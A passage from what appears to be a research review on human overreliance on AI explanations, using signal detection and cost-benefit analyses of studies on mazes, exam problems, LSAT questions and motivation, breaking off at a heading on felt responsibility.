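Under the unimodel, researchers don't need to classify her. They would ask what rule she is applying, how good it is, and how hard it is to find the facts it requires. The rule "If an answer cites a study, someone has looked into it" is easy to apply, but it is a poor rule for a language model that can invent references. Similarly, anyone who believes that true positions have more facts behind them will treat the number of factual claims in a conversation as evidence, but that rule was a poor guide in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

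Kruglanski and Thompson's work implies that a test comparing relevant with irrelevant facts should match them for length, ease of reading and position as well as number.

### Whether checking is worth the effort

Earlier studies had found that people accept about as many wrong AI answers with explanations as without them, or more. Some researchers attributed this to cognitive biases or misplaced trust. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) propose instead that people decide, perhaps subconsciously, whether engaging with the task is worth the effort.

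They describe this choice in words, but it can be simplified to an inequality. A person checks an answer when

p × q × V > C

Here p is her estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, and q is the chance that checking would find and correct the error. V is what avoiding the error is worth to her, and C is the time and effort checking takes. Without an explanation, C is about the same as the time and effort of doing the task herself, and a useful explanation reduces it.

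Suppose an AI system solves mazes and is wrong one time in five, checking always finds the error, and a correct answer earns the user 50 cents. Checking is then worth 0.2 × 1 × 50, or 10 cents. Solving a large maze alone might feel like 30 cents' worth of effort, and tracing a path that the system has highlighted might feel like 5 cents' worth, so the user will check the answer only if she has the highlighted path. If the maze is so small that checking takes 3 cents' worth of effort with or without the path, she will check either way. If a correct answer earns only 1 cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and she will never check. The explanation therefore reduces overreliance only when checking is worth more than the effort it takes with the explanation but less than the effort it takes without it.

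In their experiments, people had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI system suggested the right exit 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the path in its explanation went through a wall.

With suggestions alone, people accepted more wrong answers on medium mazes than on small ones. A highlighted path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which had 50 rows and columns, but not on the small or medium ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected a reduction on medium mazes too.

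They then made the explanation harder to use by replacing the highlighted path with a list of moves, such as "left, up, right". People accepted more wrong answers with the list than with the path, and about as many as with no explanation. This is some evidence against Liao and Sundar's explainability heuristic, because the mere presence of an explanation did not make people more trusting. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer.

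In the reward experiment, 114 people worked on large mazes. Each person could earn 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer of the AI system's wrong answers when the reward was higher. But in the statistical models, the highlighted path had a larger estimated effect (2.47) than the fifty-fold increase in pay (0.93). The hypotheses concerned only mazes that the AI system got wrong, so it is unclear from this result whether the higher reward also made people reject more right answers.

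A final experiment measured how much pay people would give up to have an explanation. Out of 100 credits, they gave up about 17 more for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written list. Vasconcelos and colleagues take this as support for their account. But the highlighted path had not reduced overreliance in medium mazes. People may value an explanation because it saves them work, whether or not it helps them catch errors.

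### What the mazes leave out

Supporters of the heuristic-systematic model could reply that its least effort and sufficiency principles already describe how people weigh effort against their need for confidence. Vasconcelos and colleagues add the option of ignoring the explanation and doing the task alone, which neither persuasion model includes. But their account does not predict whether someone who examines an argument will find it convincing.

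They also deliberately removed cues that might affect trust. They called the system only "the AI", described its answers as suggestions, and gave no accuracy figures. Their experiments therefore cannot show that source and style are unimportant. Ibrahim and colleagues discuss more recent models in which reliance also depends on people's estimates of how likely the AI system and they themselves are to be correct. Cues can affect the inequality by changing those estimates. If a chatbot's reputation and confident prose lower someone's estimate of p from 20% to 2%, checking a 50-cent answer is worth only 1 cent, so even the 5-cent check is no longer worthwhile.

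The largest difference between a maze and a chatbot's argument is in q. Anyone can see when a line crosses a wall in a maze. The woman can read the four steps about her test in a minute, but if she does not know that the rarity of the disease matters, she will hardly ever find the error by reading them. If p is 20% and q is 5%, checking an answer worth $100 to her is worth only $1. She may not realise that q is so low, so she may well check, find nothing wrong and become more confident in the 99%.

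Later evidence from explanations that are harder to verify is less encouraging. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found that people spent the longest on text explanations and found them the most persuasive, but that these explanations did little to help them tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

### Explanations that people hardly read

Spillner and colleagues asked 283 people to predict whether university students in Portugal would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, they looked at information such as grades and unpaid fees, made a first prediction, saw an AI system's suggestion, and made a final prediction. The system was right about 11 of the 15. Some people saw no explanation, while others saw highlighting, a bar chart or text showing which facts had influenced the suggestion.

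Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanations in 44.8% of cases, although the team had assumed that people would read them in detail. In the chart and text groups, one explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of participants failed to follow it, although they had passed an ordinary attention test.

The hidden instruction may exaggerate the problem. The suggestion in that case matched everyone's first choice, and people generally spent only about half as long on suggestions that agreed with them. Some people might also have noticed the strange instruction and ignored it. The result is good evidence that people skip explanations for things they already believe, but weaker evidence about what they do when an AI disagrees with them.

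When it did disagree, they switched to its suggestion 42.9% of the time. The table compares each type of explanation with no explanation. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Explanation | Time on final choice | Odds of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 1.9 times as long | 1.5 times as high (0.6–3.4) |
| Bar chart | 3.2 times as long | 4.9 times as high (1.2–20.7) |
| Text | 4.0 times as long | 6.5 times as high (2.0–21.7) |

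All three formats conveyed the same kind of information, so the large differences suggest that presentation matters. But the intervals are wide, and the chart and text groups took part in a later round with a different version of the AI system. Some of the extra time was spent reading a paragraph. Time spent on the final choice was not reliably related to switching once the researchers accounted for other factors.

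People switched 48% of the time when the AI system was right and 34% when it was wrong. This suggests they could tell right suggestions from wrong ones, though not necessarily because of the explanations. There were only two options, so whenever the system was wrong and disagreed with someone, her first choice was right. She may have kept it because the student's grades had already made her fairly sure. Among people without AI experience who saw text explanations, the figures were 76.7% and 73.3%, so they followed right and wrong suggestions almost equally often.

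Deliberating over a first choice made people less likely to switch from it. The odds of switching fell by about 18% with each doubling of the time spent on that choice. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people became attached to choices they had thought about. Better judgement does not seem to explain their resistance, because first choices that took over 20 seconds were no more accurate than those that took under two.

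The participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the suggestions, and their quick final choices were at least as accurate as their slow ones, so they were not simply careless. But someone who copied every suggestion without reading anything would have scored about 73%.

The elaboration likelihood model can account for people who do not read, since its continuum starts at no thought about the content. Its supporters could say that the participants responded to the presence or format of the explanation. Spillner and colleagues raise a similar possibility based on their own use of language models. They say people often consider that an answer has a source but not what the source contains. However, both persuasion models assume that the person's opinion has changed, which a final choice does not establish.

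### Following an answer and believing it

Following an answer means acting on it, for example by submitting it as one's own, while believing it means thinking it is true. Suppose a participant thinks a student has a 60% chance of graduating, and lowers this to 49% after the AI system predicts that the student will drop out. The participant switches her answer, although she has changed her mind only slightly and is almost undecided. Another participant goes from 95% to 55% and keeps his first answer, although the prediction has affected him far more.

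People can also follow an answer without forming an opinion about it. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as behaviour and distinguish it from trust, because people may rely on an AI system to save time, reduce their workload or explore what it can do. Someone paid a fixed amount for 15 predictions may copy a suggestion to finish sooner. Conversely, many participants in the conspiracy experiments came to believe a theory more strongly without becoming willing to post in favour of it.

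The difference between beliefs and choices matters when comparing the evidence, because Danry et al. and Costello et al. measured beliefs, whereas Vasconcelos et al. and Spillner et al. measured choices. A study could measure both by asking people how likely an answer is to be true before and after they see the explanation, and then recording what they choose. It could also ask them again once the AI system's answer is no longer on the screen.

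### Where the predictions differ

The screening test could distinguish these accounts from the two-route models. Suppose some participants get a five-page evaluation showing that the chatbot is bad at such questions, and the chatbot's only reason is the one-sentence anecdote about someone on a forum. According to the unimodel, motivation should make people respond more to the evaluation, and even unmotivated people should notice that the anecdote is weak. The two-route models normally predict that motivation will reduce the influence of the source and increase the influence of the reasons. Proponents of those models could classify the evaluation as an argument, but they would have to do so before seeing the results.

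The cost-benefit account predicts that changes outside the message will affect how people respond to it. If participants have a calculator that gives the correct probability from the three figures, fewer should accept the 99%, and they should spend less time on the chatbot's four steps. In the two-route models, people who think less about the arguments are usually influenced more by source and style. In the cost-benefit account, people with the calculator would pay less attention to the arguments, source and style because they could easily work out the answer themselves.

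If people follow answers without being persuaded, their choices should differ from their beliefs. Researchers could test this by asking participants who submit 99% to finish the task to say privately what they think the woman's chance of disease is, with no reward for any particular answer. Their estimates should be close to those of people who never saw the chatbot's answer. If the peripheral route persuaded them instead, the answer should have moved their estimates towards 99%, even if the change does not last.

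## Whether readers can tell sound AI reasoning from unsound

If people accept a chatbot's answers because of their source and style, explanations should make them more willing to accept right and wrong answers alike, since both usually come in the same fluent prose. If people instead weigh the reasons, explanations should help them tell right answers from wrong ones, but only to the extent that wrong answers come with weaker-looking reasons.

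Readers may fail to tell right AI answers from wrong ones whether they weigh the reasons or respond only to cues, because the reasons for a wrong answer can look as strong as those for a right one. An improvement in telling them apart is more informative, because readers who respond only to cues cannot improve unless the cues differ between right and wrong answers.

Most experiments record whether the answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound, and a wrong answer can have good reasons behind it. For example, regular study is a good reason to predict that a student will pass, but some students who study regularly fail. A reader who rejected every unsound explanation would still accept some wrong predictions of this kind. Logic and mathematics problems are a better test because sound reasoning about them cannot lead to a wrong answer.

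### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Accuracy is a poor measure of discrimination, because accepting every answer from a system that is usually right already gives a good score. Psychologists separate discrimination from readiness to accept with signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each answer leaves the reader with a stronger or weaker impression that it is right. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap, so the reader sets a cut-off and accepts any answer above it. If both sets follow normal curves with the same spread, two proportions are enough to estimate how far apart the curves are and where the cut-off lies:

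d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of right answers the reader accepts, and F is the share of wrong answers she accepts. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination, d′ (read "d-prime"), is 0 when the reader accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The measure c is 0 when she has no bias toward accepting or rejecting answers, and negative when she is inclined to accept. A reader with a d′ of 1 and no bias accepts 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones.

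*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports the figures needed for this calculation. In the study, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the cars, and half the participants also saw a short explanation. With only two options, anyone who did not override the verdict agreed with it. Agreement is a loose measure of acceptance, though, because nobody gave an answer before seeing the verdict, and some people would have reached the same conclusion alone.

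| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (H) | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Wrong advice accepted (F) | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Readiness to accept (c) | −0.39 | −0.49 |

Without explanations, z(H) is 0.52 and z(F) is 0.25, so d′ (their difference) is 0.27 and c (half their sum, with the sign reversed) is −0.39. Participants could barely tell right advice from wrong, and they leaned towards accepting advice.

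Explanations raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points. If they had only made people readier to accept advice and left d′ at 0.27, accuracy would still have risen by about 1.6 points, because the advice was usually right. The rest comes from the small rise in d′, which may be due to chance. The effect of explanations on agreement did not differ reliably between right and wrong advice (p ≈ .4), and Mishra and colleagues conclude that explanations did not help people tell the two apart. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that explanations improved medical students' diagnoses when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

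The used-car experiment also included an unusually clean test of a cue, which was whether two further verdicts from the same model agreed. Some participants saw these verdicts, one made from the photographs alone and the other from the specifications alone. The researchers chose the cars so that the main verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the two further verdicts agreed, which made agreement useless for judging whether the advice was right.

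When the two verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. In signal detection terms, c fell from −0.43 to −0.76, and d′ went from 0.23 to 0.17. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made no difference. The cue view predicts this pattern. However, the participants could not have known that agreement was uninformative, and in ordinary life two assessments that agree are often better evidence than one.

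### More persuasive wording

On the cue view, a more persuasive style should also lead to more acceptance. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 320 people. Half predicted whether a person in an old US census earned more than a certain amount, and the rest predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a course. Each participant made 20 predictions with the help of GPT-4o's predictions and a table of facts, such as the student's weekly study time and absences.

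A quarter of the participants saw only the model's prediction. The others also saw an explanation in one of three styles. The researchers had asked GPT-4o for neutral, mildly persuasive and extremely persuasive explanations, which were similar in length and reading difficulty. The explanations appeared word by word, as in a chatbot, to discourage skipping. After each choice, participants learned whether they had been right.

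Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would increase reliance and reduce accuracy. Reliance differed between the four groups (p = .03), but only the neutral explanations raised it reliably above the level for predictions alone. The mildly persuasive ones came close (p just under .09), and the extremely persuasive ones did not increase it further. Neither accuracy (p = .44) nor the match between people's confidence and their accuracy differed reliably between the groups.

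These results fit poorly with the idea that a persuasive manner wins people over. But the extremely persuasive explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which may have put people off, and the neutral ones were already fluent. Comparing fluent explanations with clumsy ones would test the cue view more closely, and might give a different result.

Marusich and colleagues then looked at why people relied more on the model without becoming more accurate, even though the model was right about 70% of the time. When people saw only the model's predictions, they followed right ones noticeably more often than wrong ones. When explanations were added, reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. The paper reports this exploratory analysis only as a graph, without the proportions needed to calculate d′.

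One possible reason is that an explanation highlights the facts that support the prediction. Someone looking at the table without an explanation might notice both the student's ten hours of study a week and the past failures. An explanation of why the student should pass would draw the reader's attention to the study hours. Even if she read it closely and the reason was good, she would be weighing only part of the evidence.

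People also took much longer to decide when given the extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing began only once the whole text had appeared. If they used the extra time to examine the reasons, doing so did not make them more accurate. They may instead have been rereading an odd text or wondering whether to trust it.

### Hard exam problems

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used wrong answers that did involve faulty reasoning. The problems came from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants were high-school graduates, whom the researchers expected to be able to follow an explanation but not to solve most of the problems themselves. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

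Five groups of 25 people took part. The first saw only the answer. The second saw the model's reasoning trace, the often long and untidy text it generates before answering, and the third saw a summary of the trace. The fourth saw an explanation that a different model wrote afterwards to support the answer. The fifth saw arguments for and against the answer. The table adds d′ and c, calculated from the acceptance rates.

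| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Supporting explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, every kind of explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, as measured by d′, and reasoning traces helped slightly more than two-sided arguments. Compared with the answer alone, traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and barely changed acceptance of wrong ones. These figures do not support the paper's conclusion that traces and supporting explanations made people accept answers whether or not they were right, and that only two-sided arguments helped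 them tell the difference.

Any of these differences could be due to chance. The paper reports no significance tests, and each group judged only about 100 right and 100 wrong answers. Even if every judgement were independent, the gap in d′ between the group shown the traces and the group shown only the answer would be only about 1.6 times its standard error. The experiment gives little reason to think that one-sided explanations have no effect on how well readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but it does not establish that they help.

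The researchers' own measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest for the answer alone, at 47.3%, against 43.9% for supporting explanations and 40.9% for two-sided arguments. People accepted more wrong answers with supporting explanations than without them, but false trust was lower because acceptance of right answers rose much more. A clinic worried about missed errors should look at the number of wrong answers people accept, which false trust can hide.

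When people said a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, compared with 35.6% when they said it had not. But the published figures imply that about 55% of the traces rated helpful led to correct answers, compared with 44% of those rated unhelpful. Acceptance seems to have depended on how good the reasoning looked, which was only a weak sign that the answer was correct.

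This is roughly what the argument view predicts, but it is not decisive. People gave the ratings after judging the answer, so they may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion. Superficial features can also affect how good a trace looks. Many false starts, for example, might make readers doubt the answer even if they cannot follow the chemistry. If traces with many false starts more often end in errors, that cue would help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

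### Visual puzzles and verbal logic

Explanations might help more with some kinds of problem than with others. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) began with puzzles in which people chose the missing picture from a three-by-three grid of shapes. In a study of 27 students, accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw an AI system's answer, and was 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence did not increase when they saw the answer, but rose slightly after the explanation.

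Another 100 students, in separate groups of 20, then did ten puzzles each. The AI system was wrong on four of the ten. When it was wrong, students who saw a language model's explanation still chose the correct picture 16.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% for students who saw the probabilities the model gave to each option. The remaining cases could include students who rejected the system's answer but picked another wrong one.

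The April version concluded that explanations hid the system's errors from people. A November revision, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, drops the phrase "persuasion paradox" and reports that the differences in recovery were not statistically significant (p = .055). The differences may be real, but the study had too few puzzles and people (20 per group) to establish them.

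Both versions report that explanations did better on questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, which ask people to analyse short arguments. Eighty students took part. As before, they were in groups of 20, and the model got four out of ten questions wrong.

| What people saw | Agreed when the model was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
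| Model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations increased both agreement with right answers and recovery. A greater readiness to accept would not produce this result, because it would have made recovery less common. People who recovered had rejected the wrong answer, so those who saw the model's explanations accepted at most 52.5% of wrong answers. Their d′ was therefore at least 1.2, about twice the highest figure in the exam study.

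Cohen and colleagues' result is the best example so far of people using explanations to catch errors, but it rests on four wrong answers, which the model may have explained unusually badly. They also report the same test statistic for recovery as for overall accuracy, which may be a mistake. *Explaining Too Much?* (2026), a larger study that tested 559 people on ten LSAT-style problems, found no such benefit. Summaries of a model's reasoning increased trust, but people who saw them performed at the same level as people who saw only the answer.

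The two studies used different kinds of explanation, and a summary of how a model reached its answer may be harder to check against the question than a short argument for that answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest that format also explains the difference between their own tasks. Readers can compare an explanation directly with the text of an LSAT argument, but to check an explanation of a grid of shapes, they have to translate it back into shapes and positions. However, the tasks also differed in the model used, the quality of the explanations and the usefulness of the probabilities, so the experiments cannot isolate the effect of format.

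### Arguments for both answers

A reader who sees only the case for an answer has to think of the objections herself. If the woman could read explanations for 9% and 99% side by side, she would see that only the one for 9% took into account how rare the disease is. She might still prefer 99%, but she would not have to think of the disease's rarity on her own.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people a set of difficult two-option questions. Participants knew that the model, a version of GPT-4, was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before an open conversation with it. The arguments did not improve participants' accuracy overall, but they improved it on the questions the model had got wrong.

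Reading both sides might have made people better at spotting errors, or only more sceptical. General scepticism would also have led them to reject more right answers, which outnumbered wrong ones three to one. If people accept 80% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, they are 67.5% accurate. If scepticism then cuts their acceptance of wrong answers to 61% while discrimination (d′) stays the same, they will accept only about 72% of right answers, and accuracy will fall to 64%. So if overall accuracy really held steady in the experiment, discrimination probably improved somewhat, but a study of this size could have missed a small fall in accuracy.

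In the exam study by Palod and colleagues, people who read both sides accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer. The two groups were almost equally ready to accept answers overall. This result agrees with the earlier one, and it is just as unclear whether it arose by chance.

People saw arguments on both sides for right and wrong answers alike. To get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, they must have used something in the arguments that differed between the two, such as how strained the case for the wrong answer was. The cue view could explain more caution, since an argument against an answer might work as a warning regardless of its content, but it would not explain better discrimination.

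### Contradictions and evidence

Readers can spot some flaws without knowing anything about the subject. If a test's accuracy is given as 99% in the first step of an explanation and 90% in the third, at least one of the steps must be wrong. Palod and colleagues summarise a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while inconsistencies in an explanation reduced reliance on wrong ones. Mishra and colleagues describe this reduction as specific to wrong answers.

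At least some participants must have read the explanations and compared the statements, because they could not have noticed the inconsistencies otherwise. This is quite strong evidence against a pure cue account, but it does not show that people would notice the flaw in a consistent but invalid argument, like the one for 99%.

Providing sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers in Kim's experiment, but this result is harder to interpret. Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, note that participants opened at least one source only 22–28% of the time. They suspect that the credibility of the linked sites explains much of the effect. If so, people used the links as a cue that happened to be reliable.

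In their own experiment, Warren and colleagues gave 208 people claims from fact-checking websites, together with an AI system's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents the verdict was based on. Participants could open the documents with a click, without leaving the page. They saw an explanation of the verdict, an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, or no explanation.

Most participants named the documents as the most useful source of information, regardless of whether the system was right or whether they had seen an explanation. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, and turned to them when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. The sufficiency principle would predict this, since a satisfying explanation leaves less reason to look further. Participants who trusted the system more relied more on its explanations and less on the documents.

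Readers open the documents when something already seems off, so the documents are a poor safeguard against a wrong explanation that is convincing. The experiment cannot show how much the documents improved discrimination, because every participant could open them. Participants also chose between using the system's prediction and doing more research, so someone who declined the prediction may still have thought it was probably right.

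Looking for evidence does not always expose an error either. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people read long answers from GPT-4 and could check them online. They became more confident in the answers after checking, even when the answers were wrong. Someone who looks up the details of a false answer may mostly find pages confirming the parts that are true. The woman could look up the published trials of her test, find that it really is 99% accurate, and become more confident in the false answer.

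### A route or the difficulty of checking

Readers seem best at telling sound AI reasoning from unsound when they can spot the error without knowledge they lack. Inconsistent statements meet this condition, and LSAT arguments may too, because everything needed to judge them is on the page. A wrong prediction about a car's price or a student's grade usually does not, because the reasons for it may be as good as those for a correct one.

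The cost-benefit inequality from the maze experiments describes this pattern well. An inconsistency or an opposing argument raises q, the chance that checking would find and correct an error, and also makes checking easier. The inequality has no term for the route of persuasion and is consistent with both routes. When q is low, people may accept the answer without checking because checking is unlikely to help, or they may check and find nothing wrong.

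Experiments that vary the reasons and the cues separately give better evidence about the route to persuasion. *Seeing the Reasoning* (2026) describes one in which 68 people judged factual claims with the help of a language model's reasons. People were more likely to take the model's advice when its reasons were correct than when they were incorrect. Statements of how certain the model was also made people more likely to take its advice. Danry and colleagues' tentative finding that invalid explanations persuade less also suggests that people respond to content. In both studies, some flaws may have been obvious enough to notice without much thought, and neither result rules out that cues influenced people as well.

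Researchers could use an obvious flaw to check whether people who accept a subtle one are reading closely. In the screening test example, some participants would see the original four steps for 99%, and others would see the same steps with one number changed so that two steps contradict each other. Source, tone and length would stay the same. If 70% accepted the original and 68% accepted the contradictory version, most of them were probably not reading closely. If 70% accepted the original but only 20% accepted the contradictory version, about half of all participants would accept the original despite reading closely enough to catch a contradiction. They would be missing the original error because it is hard to see, so offering them more money to look for it might not help.

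## Whether motivated users catch more wrong answers

If users accept wrong answers because of their source and style, motivating users should help, because they would read the explanation more closely and those able to find the mistake would reject the answer. If users have already read the explanation and found it convincing, more motivation should do little. It could even increase overreliance, because people who would have skipped a persuasive bad argument would now read it.

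Researchers have studied three kinds of motivation. They vary personal stakes by paying more for right answers or by describing mistakes as more serious. They study felt responsibility by telling people they will have to answer for their decisions, or by asking them afterwards whether the outcome was their own doing or the AI system's. They measure need for cognition with a short questionnaire about how much people enjoy effortful thinking, and usually split participants at the median score. Researchers can assign stakes at random but not need for cognition, so high scorers may also differ from low scorers in education or in how seriously they take an online task.

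### Personal stakes

In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a higher reward made people accept fewer wrong answers, but those answers were easy to check because anyone could see whether a path crossed a wall. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, used questions that were much harder to check. They chose questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, because the language model nearly always got these wrong. Participants could follow the model, give another answer or decline to answer.

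In three of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing for declining to answer. The table gives the share of questions that people answered correctly or declined to answer.

| Access to the model | Correct, no stakes | Correct, stakes | Declined, no stakes | Declined, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 10% | 17% | 1% | 2% |
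| Advice on request, with reminders of the stakes | 11% | 16% | 2% | 8% |
| Advice shown automatically | 7% | 14% | 1% | 7% |
| No model (range across the three experiments) | 27–28% | 27–33% | 17–35% | 21–41% |

Having money at stake raised accuracy by five to seven points among people who had the model. In the last two experiments it made no difference to people without the model, so it probably worked by making people override the advice. Because the advice was brief, the experiments mainly tested trust in a machine's answer. Motivation reduced that trust, as the cue view predicts, but not by much. Even with money at stake, people with the model were right only about half as often as people without it.

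The model was almost always wrong, so anyone who trusted it less would have done better. The experiments therefore cannot show whether motivated people were better at telling right advice from wrong.

Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found that higher stakes made overreliance on AI advice worse. In his experiment, 52 people diagnosed an imaginary bone disease in computer-generated creatures, with help from an AI system that correctly diagnosed 28 of the 40 cases. Some participants read that the disease was mild, and they could earn a bonus of £1.50. Others read that it was life-threatening, and they could earn £4.50 but needed much higher accuracy to get it. The second group took longer over their diagnoses and accepted more of the AI's wrong answers.

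Johnson's published estimates suggest that with low stakes, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct first diagnosis when the AI system contradicted it. With higher stakes, the time they took made almost no difference. Johnson's own conclusion is stronger, that under higher stakes longer deliberation went with more reliance on wrong advice.

The system gave no explanations, so flawed arguments cannot have misled anyone. Johnson suggests that people under pressure deferred to the system because they could not verify their own judgments. This is consistent with Petty and Cacioppo's model, in which people who are motivated but lack ability may have to rely on cues. A harmful effect of motivation therefore does not show that people found bad reasons convincing. The study was also small, and because both groups rated the diagnoses as equally important, it is unclear how much the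 higher stakes changed people's motivation.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to make people think by changing the interface. They borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine, where checklists and pauses interrupt a doctor's first impression. Their experiment predates ChatGPT, but it is still one of the more direct tests of whether people accept wrong answers because they are not thinking.

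The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and picked a replacement. A simulated AI system, which was right for 75% of the meals, listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements. When it was wrong, it had missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, so people could find the error by comparing the list with the picture.

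Some participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. When choosing the ingredient, people given these three forcing designs followed wrong suggestions 48% of the time instead of 64%, but overall accuracy stayed about the same. Judging from the published averages, they also followed right suggestions slightly less often, roughly 67% of the time instead of 72%. On those figures, d′, which measures how well people tell right suggestions from wrong ones, rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. The designs therefore seem to have made people more discerning as well as warier.

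The cue view would predict this for an error that people can find by looking. But the participants may not have studied the explanations any more closely. Someone who has already chosen an ingredient can keep it, and anyone who doesn't click the button won't see the wrong suggestion. When the AI system was wrong, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time with an immediate explanation and 27% with a forcing design. People without an AI system found it in the same meals 49% of the time, so some of the benefit may have come from looking at the picture without the suggestion in mind.

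Buçinca and colleagues conclude that cognitive forcing mostly benefited people with a high need for cognition. The table gives their results for ingredient choices when the AI system was wrong.

| Need for cognition | What people did | Immediate explanation | Forcing design |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Followed the wrong suggestion | 77% | 57% |
| High | Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% |
| Low | Followed the wrong suggestion | 50% | 37% |
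| Low | Found the right ingredient | 9% | 26% |

Overreliance fell significantly only in the high group, but that group's 20-point drop was not reliably larger than the low group's 13-point drop. Both groups also found the right ingredient far more often. They differed more on the complete decision, which included the replacement, with correct choices rising from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to about 7% in the low group.

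The results for immediate explanations are more surprising because, under the cue view, people who enjoy thinking should be harder to mislead. They followed 77% of the wrong suggestions, compared with 50% for the others. The others' figure was lower because they more often picked a different wrong ingredient, not because they caught more errors. People who enjoy thinking may have used the suggestions more consistently, which would have helped them on the three-quarters of meals where the AI system was right.

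### Explanations of uncertain predictions

In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) found a sharper difference between the two groups. They reanalysed two experiments in which 242 people judged loan applications or job candidates with an AI system's help. Everyone saw the system's stated confidence and either a local explanation, which gave the weight of each fact about the applicant in that prediction, or a model-centric explanation, which gave rules or a summary of the model's behaviour.

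When the system was wrong and reported low confidence, people with a low need for cognition copied its answer about 28% of the time with a model-centric explanation and 11% with a local one. Among people with a high need for cognition, copying rose from 17% with a model-centric explanation to about 24% with a local one. Everyone received an explanation, so these results compare only the two kinds.

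Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking engaged more deeply with the local explanations and rationalised the wrong predictions. These people may have been processing a bad argument through the central route. Suppose the system recommends a loan with low confidence and highlights the applicant's income and credit history. A thoughtful reader can build a good case for the loan from those facts, and the case may seem stronger the longer she thinks about it. The low confidence score is a cue against the prediction, but according to the elaboration likelihood model, cues matter less to people who are thinking hard about the arguments.

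The result for people with a low need for cognition fits dual-process models less well. If they were paying little attention to the reasons, the kind of explanation should have made little difference to them, but it did. They may have found facts about one applicant easier to use than general rules, but that would mean they were thinking about the content too.

The finding is also fragile because it rests on 133 decisions, about one for every two participants, and the interaction only just reached significance (p = .041). The regression table implies copying rates of 62% to 81% for the hiring task, much higher than those in the text, though with the same crossover. Danry and colleagues tested a related trait, cognitive reflection, and found no reliable difference between high and low scorers in resistance to deceptive explanations.

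Cau and Spano also did not vary the strength of the reasons, so we cannot confirm from their data that people with a high need for cognition were responding to the arguments. But in both their study and Buçinca's, people high in this trait followed more wrong predictions than other people did when they saw an explanation specific to the case, so enjoying thought does not seem to be enough to protect people from wrong answers.

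### Felt responsibility

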